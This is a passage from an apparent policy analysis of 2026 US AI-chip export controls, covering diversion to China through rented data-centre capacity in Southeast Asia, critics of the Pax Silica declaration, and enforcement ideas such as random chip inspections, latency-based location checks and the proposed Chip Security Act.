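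The January 2026 policy opened case-by-case review only to chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, and the Federal Register notice kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A data centre in Johor could have newer and faster chips than those. BIS also knows who the buyer is when it licenses a sale, but a Chinese company that rents through an intermediary may be invisible to it. These differences explain why BIS would want to know about rentals, but not why companies with suspected military links were acceptable buyers. Accepting them makes the American floor look negotiable to anybody with enough money to spend.

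### What critics object to

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that leaving China out will raise costs, slow innovation and cause Western companies to lose markets. The declaration does not name China, but its concern with economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer is almost certainly aimed at it. "Blockade" is too strong a word for a text that bans no trade, especially when the United States has approved so many sales to China. The article's objection to a few countries defining AI governance for everyone is stronger, and Brazil or Indonesia could make it too.

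Some of the opposition comes from inside the alliance. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica over a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government had joined the group but did not sign in November. Voters may oppose a common floor that comes with a large foreign site, even if the floor itself would protect them.

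Companies in the five listed countries have a plainer grievance, because their American rivals there are exempt from the new licences. If the rule is meant to prevent diversion, ownership is a rough guide to the risk, since Malaysian companies with careful controls need a licence but American companies with careless staff don't. Data centre operators may also dispute the rule's position on whether past deals with Chinese customers were legal, a position Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

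### Does the floor need anyone's agreement?

A dominant supplier can set a minimum for its own conditions by itself. If Singapore had forbidden its data centres to rent chips to Chinese companies and Malaysia had not, the customers would have gone across the strait to Johor and Singapore would have lost the business. Each government would therefore have had a reason to be the laxer one. The American rule removes that reason because it applies to a data centre wherever it is. As with the global minimum tax, a country gains little by dropping out, but the American rule required no negotiation.

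The supplier still needs help with enforcement. BIS cannot raid a warehouse in Penang or compel a Thai company to open its accounts. It can punish Malaysia or Thailand for failing to do so, as the new rule threatens to. But a government acting under threat will probably do only enough to satisfy BIS, and it has little reason to report problems that BIS hasn't found.

Agreement among allies matters more for keeping the floor in place. The United States replaced the diffusion rule's terms with a press release, exempted G42 from licences for nine months and approved sales to Chinese companies, without seeking any ally's agreement. Japan would be among the first countries to suffer from a better-equipped Chinese military, yet neither declaration gives it a way to object to those sales.

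Several members have something to offer in return for a say. Japan and the Netherlands supply machines that chip factories need, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. These countries could agree to keep their own controls strict as long as the United States keeps its chip controls at or above a stated minimum. Such a deal would limit the United States' freedom to trade chips for investment or diplomatic favours, which is probably why it hasn't offered one.

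The supplier's consent cannot replace an agreement among recipients on recipient conditions, such as safety testing, and Pax Silica is moving away from such an agreement. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI under the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement may have little practical effect, since governments already sign such statements and then regulate. But if Britain, Japan and South Korea wanted to promise one another that they would all insist on testing models before release, they might do better to meet outside Pax Silica, because its leader wants fewer rules of that kind.

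### What would make a floor hold

Sharing incident reports would be the easiest step. If Singapore caught a broker using a false end-user certificate, it could tell Thailand and Malaysia before the broker set up there under another name. Checking customs records against each other would also help, since the gap between Malaysia's server exports and China's server imports appeared only when someone compared the two countries' figures. But BIS has listed five countries for their risk of diversion, so a government that reports honestly gives BIS evidence for listing it. BIS could fix this by promising not to hold self-reported cases against a government. Its plan to give weight to cooperation on enforcement is a step in that direction.

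Inspectors can catch large thefts without checking every chip. Suppose a data centre has received 10,000 chips and 500 of them have gone to China. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 have gone, the chance drops to about 26%, but 50 chips would not train a frontier model. Singapore would probably accept inspectors from several signatories, as the IAEA's come from many countries, more readily than American officials alone. Counting chips would not show who rents them, so inspectors would also need to see customer records, which operators will resist sharing because they are commercially valuable.

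A rule against undercutting would address bidding down directly. If South Korea refused a data centre project because the investor would not disclose its customers, the rule would bar the other members from accepting the same project on easier terms, or at least require them to consult South Korea first. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have a similar understanding about some of the exports that one of them has refused. The rule would have to bind the United States as well, or Washington could exempt a favoured country while the rest kept to stricter terms. Governments would also have to tell one another about the projects they refused, and so admit that they had turned investment away.

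Checks on a chip's location would depend least on trust between governments. A secure server in Singapore sends a signal to the chip and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The check would not show whether a chip was in Singapore or in Johor, just across the strait. A smuggler could also stop the chip from answering, although silence from a thousand chips would be a reason to inspect. The check would also miss the activity that BIS's new rule is about, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Singapore is still in its approved location.

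The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, it would require location verification on advanced chips for export within 180 days of becoming law, and would require licence holders to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. A law would be harder for an administration to suspend than the diffusion rule was. It would also apply to every buyer at once, so recipients would have no choice about the checks, but none would be at a disadvantage for accepting them.
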